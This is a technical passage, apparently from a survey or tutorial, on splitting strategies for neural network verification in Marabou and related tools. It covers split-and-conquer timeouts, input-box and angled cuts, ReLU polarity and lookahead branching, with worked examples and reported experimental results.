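Marabou's developers have published several sets of values. In the 2019 version, the mode was called divide-and-conquer. It put the whole query in the queue first and split it only if it timed out. The 2020 version by Wu and colleagues splits the query before the first solver call. Marabou's README gives a third set of values in an example command.

| Setting | N0 | T0 | N | F |
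|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 experiments, 4 cores | 1 | 5 s | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2020 experiments, 8 cores | 8 | 10% of the network size, in seconds | 4 | 1.5 |
| README example, 4 workers | 16 | 5 s | 16 | 1.5 |

The first timeout changed the most between 2019 and 2020. If network size means the number of ReLUs, the 2020 rule gives the ACAS Xu networks 30 s, six times the earlier value, and the three digit-recognition networks between 10 and 40 s. A timeout that grows with the network is reasonable, since each step of the solver takes longer on a larger network. Wu and colleagues chose their values with a grid search, trying out combinations on a small subset of their test queries. They report only the values they chose, so it is unclear how much worse the others were.

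These values also suited a limit of one hour per query. Under the 116 seconds that the 2026 competition allowed for an ACAS Xu query, a first timeout of 30 s would let only two calls in a row time out, after 30 and 45 s, before the limit cut off the third. With a first timeout of 5 s, six calls in a row could time out with 12 s left. A user with a short overall limit therefore needs a much smaller T0 than the 2020 rule gives.

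For a separate experiment with up to 1,000 cloud workers, Wu and colleagues went back to T0 = 5 s and made N depend on the number of workers p:

N = 2^⌊(5 + log2 p)/3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 4 parts for 4 workers, 8 parts for 16 and 16 parts for 1,000. A larger N supplies work to idle workers sooner. If only one hard subquery remains and all its parts keep timing out, cutting by four takes five rounds to produce 1,000 subqueries, and cutting by 16 takes three.

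Marabou's command-line options for N0 and N take the exponent of a power of two, so the value 4 produces 2^4 = 16 parts. To get the N = 4 of the 2019 and 2020 experiments, the user has to enter 2. The README's example makes 16 parts each time, but the README describes it as having "4 initial splits". The change *Use vnncomp Marabou options by default* (Alberti, 2022) also set both options to 4 in CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers, following the options that Marabou used in the annual competition.

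Marabou's README recommends running a portfolio of differently seeded copies of the solver, instead of split-and-conquer, on machines with fewer than about 30 threads. This is close to the 32-core threshold that Wilson and colleagues found for SMT solvers. Marabou's repository also includes a notebook, SplitAndConquerGuide, with timed examples and rules of thumb for setting the split-and-conquer parameters.

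### Adjusting the values from a log

A smaller T0, a smaller F or a larger N makes the algorithm create new subqueries more often. A user can record the depth, timeout, running time and answer of every call to see whether the algorithm creates them too often or too rarely.

If T0 is too small, most of the first calls time out, and the solver repeatedly loads the network and computes bounds without getting far into the search. If T0 is too large, the log contains long periods in which one or two calls are running, the queue is empty and the other workers are idle. In the trace, with T0 = 10 s, the run would take 28 s instead of 15.5 s, assuming that the same two subqueries still timed out, and the timeouts would use 48% of the CPU time. With T0 = 4 s, it would take 13 s. Below 3 s, one of the parts that finished in the first round would also time out, adding at least four calls.

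The right number of parts, N, depends on how much a cut helps. When N is too small, the parts of a subquery that timed out mostly time out too, and the log contains long chains in which the depth increases but few subqueries finish. Long chains can also mean that the solver is cutting in the wrong place, and then a larger N only produces more hard subqueries. When N is too large, dozens of parts finish in about the time it takes to load the network, and the solver could probably have handled several of them as one subquery.

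A value of F close to 1 also gives long chains, but the running times help to distinguish this cause from others. If the parts keep timing out and then finish soon after a small increase in the timeout, the timeout is growing too slowly. If F is very large, the timeout grows too quickly. With F = 3, the timeouts are 5, 15, 45 and 135 s, so after two or three cuts a hard subquery can occupy one worker for minutes before other workers can share it. In the trace, F = 3 would raise the wall-clock time to 23 s and F = 1 would reduce it to 13 s. F = 1 is faster there because the parts happen to become easy after few cuts. A value above 1 makes such queries somewhat slower but lets the others terminate.

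N0 should normally be at least the number of workers. Under the 2019 rule, which starts from the whole query, three of four cores would be idle until the first timeout. A somewhat larger N0 also helps even out the load, because a worker that finishes an easy part early can take another from the queue. The drawback is that even easy queries are split into N0 parts.

### Using subqueries to choose the solver's settings

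A solver has many settings besides these four, such as its rules for choosing the next case split. Developers usually tune them in advance on a collection of similar problems, but a user with one unusual query has no such collection. TACO, a method by Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, instead splits the query itself and tries different settings on a few of the parts before solving the rest.

The parts for this test must be neither too easy nor too hard. If every setting solves a part immediately, the part doesn't show which setting is better, and if a part takes an hour, testing many settings on it takes too long. TACO therefore picks parts at random and runs each with randomly chosen settings and a budget. It keeps a part for tuning if the effort needed to solve it falls between a lower and an upper limit. If the budget runs out, TACO splits the part again and can raise the budget for the new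 parts by a constant factor, as split-and-conquer does. Every part that TACO solves at this stage is also one fewer to solve later.

TACO then searches for settings that lower the total cost on the chosen parts. It repeatedly proposes a change to the current settings and runs the solver again. It always accepts a change that does not raise the cost, and sometimes accepts one that does, so that the search does not get stuck at settings that are only better than similar ones. TACO makes at most a fixed number of proposals because the user is waiting while it searches.

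Settings that work well on a few parts may not work on the others, so TACO collects a fresh set of parts and compares the new settings with the defaults. If the new settings are better, it uses them for all remaining parts. If not, it tries the new settings on each part up to the budget and then switches to the defaults. The comparison favors the new settings because TACO collects the fresh parts by running the solver with those settings and keeps only the parts it solves within the budget. Switching to the defaults limits the damage from poor settings only if the comparison detects that they are poor.

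On one hard SAT problem, checking whether two multiplier circuits are equivalent, cube-and-conquer took 242 seconds without TACO and 139 seconds with it. The parallel solver Painless took 1,088 seconds and the sequential solver Kissat took 5,279. Cube-and-conquer suits this type of problem especially well, so its lead over Painless and Kissat is not typical. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska also report consistent gains over plain cube-and-conquer across a range of hard SAT problems and neural network queries. Wilson, Narodytska and colleagues apply a similar idea to SMT formulas in *Per-Instance Subproblem Generation for Strategy Selection in SMT* (2025). They run several candidate strategies on smaller problems derived from a formula and use the results to predict which strategy will be best for the original.

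## Splitting the input box

Input splitting works because every bound in the network is computed from the input ranges, so narrowing the range of one input also narrows the bounds in later layers. The ranges of some weighted sums in the first hidden layer then no longer straddle zero, which fixes their ReLUs as active or inactive and further tightens the bounds on the next layer.

In the running example, x1 lies in [−2, 1], x2 lies in [−2, 2], and y ≥ 4.5 counts as a violation. Interval propagation resolves this query after a single cut at x2 = 0. Wu and colleagues illustrate input splitting on the same box but cut it at the midpoint of x1's range.

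| Part of the box | Range of b1 | Range of b2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | [−4, 3] | [−4, 3] | 6 |
| x2 in [0, 2] | [−2, 3] | [−4, 1] | 4 |
| x2 in [−2, 0] | [−4, 1] | [−2, 3] | 4 |
| x1 in [−2, −0.5] | [−4, 1.5] | [−4, 1.5] | 3 |
| x1 in [−0.5, 1] | [−2.5, 3] | [−2.5, 3] | 6 |

The cut on x1 settles only one half. The other still has a bound of 6, so the solver must split it again. If it now cuts x2 at 0, y is at most 4 in both new parts and the proof is complete. If it keeps cutting x1, it never finishes, because b1 and b2 can both reach 3 in any box that contains x1 = 1 and the full range of x2.

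Raising x1 raises both sums, but raising x2 raises one and lowers the other. The bound of 6 uses x2 = 2 in the first sum and x2 = −2 in the second, and only a cut on x2 separates these two values.

None of these cuts fixes a ReLU, but one more cut does. In the part where x2 lies in [1, 2], b2 lies in [−4, 0], so the second ReLU is inactive and y equals f1. The bound on y is then 3, the true maximum.

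Cutting the input box into small enough pieces makes interval bounds as accurate as the user likes. Wang and colleagues prove this for ReluVal, their symbolic-interval verifier. If every input range is cut into N equal pieces, the computed output range is wider than the true one by at most 2·L·w/N, where w is the width of the input box and L limits how fast the output bounds can widen as the box widens. A network with d inputs needs N^d boxes, so halving this limit on the error takes 32 times as many boxes when there are five inputs.

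### Choosing which input to cut

The simplest rule is to halve the input with the widest range. In the running example, it picks x2, whose range has width 4, compared with 3 for x1. The rule takes almost no computation, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that it ignores how the network depends on each input. The rule's choice also depends on the units. If a distance runs from 400 to 10,000 and an angle from −3.14 to 3.14, the rule halves the distance 11 times before it cuts the angle. The inputs therefore need to be put on a common scale before their widths are compared.

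Marabou's 2019 version used a more complex rule that repeatedly sampled the network before each choice. Wu and colleagues report that the sampling added considerable overhead and that both rules worked reasonably well on networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks.

ReluVal uses gradients to choose which input to bisect. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. This rate varies within a box because each unfixed ReLU may have slope 0 or 1, so ReluVal works backwards from the output to compute the range of possible gradients. For each input, it multiplies the largest absolute gradient by the width of the input's range. This product is called the smear value, and ReluVal bisects the input with the highest one.

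The steering example from the ReluVal paper illustrates the rule. The inputs are a distance d in [4, 6] and an angle a in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2d + 3a, the other computes d + a, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the output to [0, 22], but the property requires an output of at most 20. Both neurons are always active, so the output equals d + 2a and the gradients are 1 and 2. The smear value is 1 × 2 = 2 for the distance and 2 × 4 = 8 for the angle. Halving the angle's range gives output bounds of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which prove the property, while halving the distance's range gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], which don't prove it because the second upper bound exceeds 20.

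In tests on ACAS Xu, this rule reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by about 11% compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order, and reduced the running time by up to 96%. A small change in depth can save this much time because the number of boxes doubles with each level. In a full tree 40 levels deep, removing four levels leaves a sixteenth of the boxes.

Anyone reimplementing the rule should use the paper's formula rather than its pseudocode. The pseudocode multiplies the width by the gradient's upper bound instead of its largest absolute value, so an input would rank last if the output always fell steeply as that input rose.

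On the running example, the smear rule cuts the worse input first. The gradient of y lies between 0 and 2 for x1 and between −1 and 1 for x2, so the smear values are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, and the rule cuts x1. In the half that remains unsolved, x1 has a smear value of only 3, so the rule cuts x2 next, which finishes the search. The search examines five boxes in all, including the original, compared with three under the widest-range rule.

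A second optimization in ReluVal avoids this detour. If the gradient for an input never changes sign, the output is highest at one end of that input's range and lowest at the other, so ReluVal replaces the range with its two end values. In the running example, y never falls as x1 rises, so only x1 = −2 and x1 = 1 need checking. At x1 = −2, neither sum can exceed 0, so y is 0. At x1 = 1, only x2's range is left to split. This optimization reduced running time by 17% on average.

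A cut is useful when it removes overestimation. The smear value measures how far an input can move the output, and an input can move the output far without causing overestimation. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019), which built on ReluVal's approach, found experimentally that splits based on input-output gradients were generally inefficient. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) instead takes the gradient of the size of the computed output set, which measures how much each input contributes to the looseness of the bounds. This rule did better than the ordinary gradient on ACAS Xu and on a set of language-processing networks.

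Other verifiers score the inputs using the bounds themselves. Many bound propagation methods express the output bound as a linear formula in the inputs, whose coefficients indicate which inputs affect the bound most. *ReCIPH* (Durand, Lemesle and colleagues, 2022) used such coefficients to choose which input to split, and needed up to one or two orders of magnitude fewer subproblems on benchmarks that included ACAS Xu. The rule adds no computation because the verifier has already calculated the coefficients. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, describes a choice between splitting the input with the widest range and splitting the one to which the bound is most sensitive.

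A score based on the coefficients of a linear bound can pick the wrong input too. For the running example, the linear bound from the first section is y ≤ 3(2·x1 + 8)/7, which does not contain x2, so the score also picks x1. The mistake matters less here than with plain intervals. Cutting x1 lowers the linear bound from 4.29 to 3.82 in the worse half, while cutting x2 lowers it to 3.6 in both halves. For a network with five inputs, a verifier could also try all five cuts, which would take ten rounds of bound propagation.

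### Cutting at once or after a timeout

For each box, ReluVal computes the output bounds and drops the box if they rule out a violation. Otherwise it runs the network on the box's midpoint to check for a counterexample and, if the midpoint isn't one, immediately bisects the box. Neurify, its successor from the same group, also splits the input region rapidly on ACAS Xu. The Neurify paper, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), reports that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on those networks, mainly because of tighter bounds.

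Marabou splits lazily, dividing a box only after its complete solver has timed out on it. If Marabou's first timeout is 30 seconds, an eager verifier will have examined thousands of boxes before Marabou makes its second round of splits.

Eager cutting suits queries that a moderate number of cuts can settle. At an assumed one millisecond per box, a full tree 20 levels deep takes about 35 minutes on one core, and each further level doubles the time. This growth is consistent with the slowdown that Wu and colleagues saw in Neurify.

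Finding counterexamples is a separate difficulty. Neurify samples points at random to find them on ACAS Xu, so its success on SAT queries depends partly on luck, as Wu and colleagues note. If the forbidden region in the running example is changed to y ≥ 3, the query is SAT, but only at two corners of the box, (1, 2) and (1, −2). The midpoint of a box is never one of its corners, so ReluVal's procedure would keep bisecting around those corners until it reached its preset limit and reported a timeout. A complete solver can find such a corner directly, because it searches for an assignment that satisfies all the constraints.

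Eager bisection can also map where a network fails. One ReluVal experiment fixed four of the five ACAS Xu inputs and varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces, which takes 18 rounds of halving. It found no violations for distances up to 6,402.36 and violations beyond that. An engineer can use such a result to restrict when the network operates, which is harder to do with a list of ReLU phases.

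### Why the method weakens as inputs multiply

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving every input range once gives 2^5 = 32 boxes. Doing the same for the digit images in MNIST, a standard test set, would give 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236, because each image has 784 pixels. Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on malware detectors, one of which has 545,334 inputs.

A verifier does not have to split every input, but on an image, each split achieves very little. Suppose that all the inputs have equally wide ranges and that a first-layer neuron gives them weights of equal size. Halving one input's range then narrows the neuron's range by 10% if there are five inputs, but by only 0.06% if there are 784.

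Ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 subqueries, however many inputs the network has. With five inputs, that is enough to halve each input twice, so the neuron's range shrinks to a quarter of its width. With 784 inputs, only ten pixels can be halved in each subquery, and the neuron keeps 99.4% of its range. Almost every ReLU that was unfixed before the splits remains unfixed, so each of the 1,024 workers receives a query about as hard as the original. In tests by Wu and colleagues, parallel input splitting solved fewer image queries than Marabou's ordinary solver did on a single core. The ordinary solver did not divide the query beforehand and split only on ReLU phases during its search.

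That comparison doesn't separate the effect of input splitting from that of Marabou's other features. An experiment on three MNIST networks comes closer. Wang and colleagues gave ReluVal the tighter bounds from Neurify but kept its input bisection, which let it settle 15% more cases on average. Neurify, which has the same bounds but splits on neurons for these networks, settled up to 65% more. It uses its gradient score to rank unfixed neurons rather than inputs. Verification research has also moved toward splitting on neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes input splitting as intractable for image classification and ReLU splitting as the approach that scales better.

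How well input splitting works depends on the number of inputs that can vary independently, which may be much smaller than the network's total. Wang and colleagues also tested a self-driving car's steering network, which had 30,000 inputs. One property allowed the brightness of the whole image to change. Because all the pixels rose or fell together, Neurify could bisect all their ranges at once, as if the network had one input. For a brightness change of up to 10, it proved the steering angle safe on all ten test images. When each pixel could change by up to 10 independently, it found violations on all ten. The second property is much more demanding, so splitting alone does not explain the difference.

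### Networks with few inputs

By default, Marabou 2.0 splits the input box only when the network has ten inputs or fewer. Wu and colleagues used the same limit to choose other settings in their 2020 experiments. For networks with ten inputs or fewer, they turned on symbolic bound tightening, which benefits most from narrow input ranges, and let the solver split on a ReLU after one failed repair instead of 20.

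Robot controllers often fall below the limit. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) studied networks that steer a small wheeled robot towards a target without a map. Each network has nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, the angle to the target and the distance to it. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and three outputs, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. They trained 780 such networks, each of which reached the target in at least 96% of training runs.

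Some of these networks can trap the robot in a loop. For example, the robot might turn right, then left, and be back where it started. Because the network is deterministic, the robot then repeats the two turns forever. To search for loops of k steps, a user builds one query from k copies of the network. Constraints describe how each action changes the robot's readings and require the last state to equal the first. If the query is SAT, the solution gives a state from which the robot loops forever.

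Each extra step adds another 32 ReLUs to the query, but the input to the joined network is still the initial state, so input splitting remains practical as the loops get longer. Wu and colleagues describe using split-and-conquer to search separate regions of initial states in parallel. Marabou found loops in networks where gradient-based searches found none, and the loops also occurred on the physical robot.

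### Cutting at an angle

A cut on a single input is parallel to one side of the box, but the boundary between a ReLU's two phases usually runs at an angle. In the running example, the first ReLU changes phase along the line x1 + x2 = 0. Following such a line may take many small boxes, and sometimes no number of boxes is enough.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two inputs u and v, both in [0, 1]. The network computes ReLU(u) + ReLU(v − u), which equals the larger of u and v, so the output never exceeds 1. Symbolic bounds on the whole box give a maximum of 1.5. If the verifier repeatedly halves the range of u, v − u can still be slightly positive or clearly negative in the part closest to 1, however narrow that part becomes. The second ReLU therefore stays unfixed there, and the computed maximum stays slightly above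 1.

One cut along the line u = v solves the problem. Where v ≥ u, the second ReLU is active and the output is u + (v − u) = v. Where v ≤ u, it is inactive and the output is u. The output is at most 1 in both parts.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts automatically. A hyperplane is the equivalent of a line in a space with more dimensions, and DCut finds a suitable one as follows:

1. Bound propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, both written as linear formulas in the inputs.
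2. DCut scores the unfixed neurons by their bounds and weights and picks the highest.
3. It creates up to three parts. The neuron is certainly active where its lower formula is at least 0, and certainly inactive where its upper formula is at most 0. The third part covers any inputs in between, where the neuron may still be in either phase.
4. For each part, DCut rotates the coordinates so that one new input variable measures the distance from the cut. This amounts to adding a linear layer in front of the network.
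5. A linear-programming solver computes the ranges of the new variables. The linear programs contain only the inputs and the earlier cuts, not the neurons, so they stay small.
6. DCut propagates bounds in the new coordinates and then again in the old ones, and keeps the tightest results from both, along with every phase it has established.

The second pass in step 6 is necessary even in the example with u and v. The new coordinates still give a maximum of 1.5 because they enclose the triangular part in a larger rectangle. But they show that the second ReLU is active, and with that fact the old coordinates give the exact answer.

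For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the two formulas are identical, and the cut has the same effect as fixing the neuron's phase. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) had already proved that cutting the input region along every neuron's boundary makes a linear relaxation exact for a network with one hidden layer. With n neurons, this takes up to 2^n parts. The running example needs four, one for each combination of phases.

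An ordinary cut sometimes works better than an angled one. In the running example, cutting along x1 + x2 = 0 fixes the first ReLU, but plain interval arithmetic then bounds y by 3 on one side and 5 on the other, so the second side needs another cut. Cutting at x2 = 0 fixes neither ReLU, but neither half needs another cut.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks, using a machine with 16 cores. DCut analyzed fewer subproblems on 94% of the queries. On one query for property 1, it proved 17,532 subproblems safe, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal. On one for property 3, the numbers were 64 and 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 12% of the queries, because it has to solve linear programs for every cut. It took less than ten seconds on 91% of the queries, with an average of 0.69 seconds for those.

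The smaller trees may not be due to the cuts alone, because DCut, which is built on ReluVal's code, also uses Neurify's tighter bounds. Hjort and Rezine do not report running ReluVal with those bounds. DCut is not guaranteed to terminate, and whether it does depends on the quality of the bounds and the choice of neurons. Hjort and Rezine suspect that angled cuts help most when a property depends on a strong correlation between several inputs, and suggest using a method that needs less computation otherwise. They leave combining the cuts with Marabou to future work. Marabou already accepts any linear constraint on the inputs, so a user who knows of such a correlation could add the cut by hand and submit the two sides as separate queries.

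## Splitting on ReLU phases

Fixing the phase of one ReLU removes one nonlinear constraint from a query, regardless of how many inputs the network has. Marabou 2.0 splits queries this way for parallel solving when the network has more inputs than a set limit, which is ten by default. The solver must choose which ReLU to split on from hundreds or thousands, and a poor choice can produce two parts that are each as hard as the original query.

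### What each phase adds

As in a solver's own case splits, the inactive subquery gains b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and the active one gains b > 0 and f = b. Adding the equation f = b forces a simplex-based solver to recompute its whole table of equations. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by giving each ReLU an extra variable, a = f − b, before the search starts. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so a ≥ 0. The active phase then adds only the bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive phase adds b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out. Wu and colleagues found that Marabou's simplex engine ran in less than half the time once splits changed only bounds.

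In the running example, b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2, and the output is y = f1 + f2, with a violation when y ≥ 4.5. Splitting on the first ReLU has the same effect as the angled cut along x1 + x2 = 0. In the inactive half, y is at most 3, so it contains no violation.

In the active half, x2 must be at least −1, which lowers the upper bound on b2 from 3 to 2, but intervals still allow y to reach 5. The solver therefore splits this half on the second ReLU:

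- If b2 is inactive, y equals b1 and is at most 3.
- If b2 is active, y equals b1 + b2 = 2·x1 and is at most 2.

None of the three final parts allows y ≥ 4.5, so the query is UNSAT, although cutting x2 at zero needed only two parts.

### Balance and polarity

Wu and colleagues illustrate the choice of ReLU with two possible splits. One gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds to solve, and the other gives parts that take 150 and 160. Both add up to 310 seconds of CPU time, but with two workers the unbalanced split takes 300 seconds of wall-clock time and the balanced one takes 160.

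Split-and-conquer limits the damage from an unbalanced split because it splits any part that times out into smaller parts, but it can't make up for splits that don't simplify the query. Wu and colleagues found that for many possible splits, one or both parts took about as long as the original query, or longer. When both parts do, two workers finish no sooner than one and use twice the CPU time.

Solving both halves to see how long they take would defeat the purpose, so Wu and colleagues estimate the balance from the neuron's bounds. If the value b before activation lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, the polarity of the ReLU is

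p = (l + u) / (u − l).

Polarity is 0 when the range is symmetric around zero. It approaches 1 when the range is almost entirely positive and −1 when it is almost entirely negative. Both ReLUs in the running example have the range [−4, 3], so their polarity is −1/7, or about −0.14. A ReLU with the range [−1, 9] has a polarity of 8/10, or 0.8.

Splitting the ReLU with the range [−1, 9] leaves b in [−1, 0] in the inactive half and in [0, 9] in the active half. In the inactive half, the output is fixed at 0, which tightens the bounds in later layers. In the active half, the output can still be anywhere in [0, 9], so this half is likely to be almost as hard as the original query.

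*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example of how much the order of splits can matter. Two inputs, x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], feed two ReLUs that compute 2·x1 and x1 − x2. The output is the second ReLU's output minus the first's, and an output of −0.5 or less violates the property. If the solver splits on the first ReLU, its inactive half has x1 ≤ 0. The second ReLU must then be inactive too, so the output is 0 and that half needs no further splits. If the solver starts with the second ReLU, its inactive half still allows every value of x1, so the first ReLU remains unfixed. The polarities are 0 for the first ReLU and −0.33 for the second, so starting with the ReLU whose polarity is nearest zero gives the better order here.

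Polarity is also related to how loose the linear bounds are. The line that bounds a ReLU from above runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and its largest distance from the ReLU, at b = 0, is −l·u/(u − l). This distance equals w(1 − p²)/4, where w = u − l is the width of the range. For a given width, it is largest when p = 0, so splitting a ReLU with polarity zero removes the most overestimation.

The same formula shows that polarity has a weakness because it ignores the width of the range. A ReLU with the range [−0.1, 0.1] has a polarity of 0 and a gap of only 0.05, while one with the range [−10, 30] has a polarity of 0.5 and a gap of 7.5. A rule based on polarity alone would still split the first. Polarity also ignores the weights in later layers, so it can favor a neuron that barely affects the output.

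### Why early layers come first

The branching rule in the 2020 version of split-and-conquer compares only the first k% of the unfixed ReLUs, counting from the input side of the network, and picks the one whose polarity is nearest zero. Wu and colleagues set k to 5. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network are unfixed, the rule compares the first 15, all in the first hidden layer. On the largest digit network they tested, which has 20 layers of 20 neurons, it compares exactly the first layer. As the search fixes early neurons, the candidates come from deeper in the network.

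Wu and colleagues favor early layers because more ReLUs depend on them, so a tighter bound there can tighten many others. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) supports this reasoning with a different splitting rule, based on symbolic bounds. In this method, each unfixed ReLU introduces an error term that spreads through the later layers. Splitting the ReLU removes its error from the output bounds (the direct effect) and tightens the bounds of later ReLUs, which shrinks the errors they introduce (the indirect effect).

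They score each neuron by adding the two effects, working backwards from the last hidden layer. Suppose a neuron's error adds 1 to the upper bound of a later neuron, and that upper bound is 4. They assume that splitting the earlier neuron would remove a quarter of the later neuron's error, so they add a quarter of the later neuron's score to the earlier neuron's score. Neurons in the last hidden layer have no indirect effect, because no ReLUs come after them.

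Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the score with and without the indirect effect on a digit network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Both versions solved 75 queries. The full score needed 8,643 branches on average and 31.6 seconds, compared with 174,040 branches and 429.9 seconds for the direct effect alone. The experiment shows that ignoring a split's influence on later ReLUs can greatly increase the number of branches and the solving time, though it doesn't test the 5% rule itself. Polarity takes less computation, since it needs only the two bounds that the solver already has.

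### Which phase to try first

Wu and colleagues also use polarity to decide which phase of the chosen ReLU the solver explores first. The solver starts with the active phase if the polarity is positive and the inactive phase if it is negative. This is always the phase with the wider range of b, which they reason is more likely to contain a solution.

The order in which the two halves are searched matters most for SAT queries, because the search can stop at the first solution. In a parallel run, it matters when there are more subqueries than workers, and within each worker's search. If both halves start immediately on separate workers, neither has to wait for the other.

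The version of Marabou that Wu and colleagues tested also used this rule to repair violated ReLUs. Suppose b has the range [−2, 1] and the current assignment has b = −1 and f = 1. The solver can set f to 0, which fits the inactive phase, or set b to 1, which fits the active phase. The polarity is −0.33, so the solver sets f to 0.

Wu and colleagues also saw a small improvement on UNSAT queries, even though the order of the phases should make little difference there because the solver has to refute both. They suggest that different repairs led the solver to split on the ReLUs in a better order.

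The direction rule does not depend on the output condition. In the running example, both ReLUs have negative polarity, so the solver would try the inactive phase first, even though the violation requires a large output and only active ReLUs contribute to that output. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* keeps DEEPSPLIT's choice of ReLU but changes which of the open subproblems the verifier examines next.

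### Removing unbalanced ReLUs before splitting

Some networks contain many ReLUs that cannot give a balanced split. Wu and colleagues try to fix these in advance with a preprocessing method called iterative propagation:

1. Take an unfixed ReLU and choose the phase that looks easier to refute, the one with the smaller range.
2. Add that phase's constraints to the query and run the solver for a short time, two seconds in their main experiments.
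3. If the answer is UNSAT, fix the ReLU permanently to the other phase.
4. If the solver times out, leave the ReLU unfixed.
5. Repeat for every other unfixed ReLU. If the pass has fixed any ReLUs, start another pass, and stop when a pass fixes none.

Step 3 is sound because the ReLU must be either active or inactive in any solution. If no solution has it inactive, for example, every solution has it active. A SAT result in step 2 would answer the original query, but Wu and colleagues ignore this case because in practice it occurs only on very easy queries.

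In the running example, b1's active phase has the smaller range, [0, 3]. The solver refutes that phase with one more split, as above, and fixes b1 as inactive. The bound y ≤ 3 then settles the whole query.

Ordinary bound propagation fixes a ReLU only if no input in the box can put it in the other phase, whereas iterative propagation fixes it if no *violating* input can. In this example, many inputs in the box make b1 positive, but none of them makes y reach 4.5. A phase fixed this way remains valid in every subquery of the same query, but not in a query about a different property of the same network.

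If the query is UNSAT, the solver could refute either phase of any ReLU given enough time, so preprocessing with a long time limit amounts to trying to solve the whole query. Wu and colleagues tested different limits on 120 benchmarks, 40 each from ACAS Xu, an aircraft-taxiing network and digit recognition. Each run had 32 cores and an hour of wall-clock time. Longer limits fixed more ReLUs and shortened the later search, but raising the limit beyond eight seconds per ReLU did not reduce the total time further.

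One pass over 300 unfixed ReLUs takes at most 600 seconds of CPU time with a two-second limit and 2,400 seconds with an eight-second limit. Workers can test different ReLUs independently, so on 32 cores the pass takes at most about 19 or 75 seconds of wall-clock time. The experiment compared only queries that every setting solved, so it may understate the value of a longer limit on the hardest queries, where there is more search time to save.

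On easy queries, the preprocessing can take longer than the search it is supposed to shorten. Marabou 2.0 still includes iterative propagation among its seven methods for tightening bounds, but does not run it by default.

### Testing splits before choosing one

Like lookahead in SAT solving, iterative propagation tries out phases, but it does so to fix them rather than to rank possible splits. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try phases for both purposes. They added the method to Marabou and to α-β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors.

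Marabou first selects ten candidate ReLUs using a measure similar to polarity. It then tries splitting on each candidate, splits each half again, and counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If one half fixes m ReLUs and the other fixes n, the split scores m·n/(m + n + 1). A split that fixes nine ReLUs in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. Marabou combines the scores from the two levels with the same formula.

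The formula that Davis and colleagues print for selecting candidates contains an error. It scores each candidate by the larger of u/l and l/u and ranks higher scores first, but both ratios are negative because l is below zero. A symmetric range therefore scores −1, the lowest possible value, and a very unbalanced one scores close to 0. Taking the smaller of the two absolute values would favor balanced ranges, as intended.

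The trial splits can also fix the phases of other ReLUs for the rest of the search. After trying both phases of one ReLU, the solver gives every other neuron the lower of its two lower bounds and the higher of its two upper bounds. If a neuron's range is [0.2, 3] in one half and [0.5, 4] in the other, it must lie in [0.2, 4], so it is active in both. Unlike iterative propagation, this does not require the solver to refute either half.

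Davis and colleagues used lookahead only for the top five levels of the search and a faster rule below them. One of these faster rules was BaBSR, a common score that estimates how much each split would improve the verifier's bounds. On 235 queries about patterns of neuron activity, Marabou solved 30 with BaBSR alone and 47 with lookahead added. On 500 queries for a digit network with two layers of 256 neurons, it solved 370 without lookahead and 369 with it.

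The gain on the activation-pattern queries was sensitive to the settings. Changing the depth setting from five to four or six reduced the number solved from 47 to 36, still above 30. The trial splits also take time, which slowed one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. A hard query dropped from 538 to 66 seconds, seven of which were spent on lookahead.

These experiments tested lookahead as a guide for a solver's own search. Five levels of splits produce up to 32 subqueries, so lookahead could also choose the splits for a parallel run with 32 initial parts, but Davis and colleagues do not report testing this.

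### Splitting on sign activations

Phase splitting works for any activation function made of a few linear pieces. A binarized neural network stores many of its weights and neuron outputs as single bits. Its activation function is usually sign(b), which equals 1 if b ≥ 0 and −1 if b < 0. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou to such networks.

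A split on f = sign(b) adds b ≥ 0 and f = 1 in the positive phase, and b < 0 and f = −1 in the negative phase. Unlike the phases of a ReLU, these two phases cannot both include b = 0, because the sign function jumps there. If the negative phase included b = 0, the solver could accept an assignment with b = 0 and f = −1, which the network never produces.

Simplex works with non-strict inequalities, so Marabou replaces b < 0 with b ≤ −ε for a small positive number ε. This leaves a gap between −ε and 0 that neither half covers. Amir and colleagues therefore state that the method is sound and complete only if ε is small enough.

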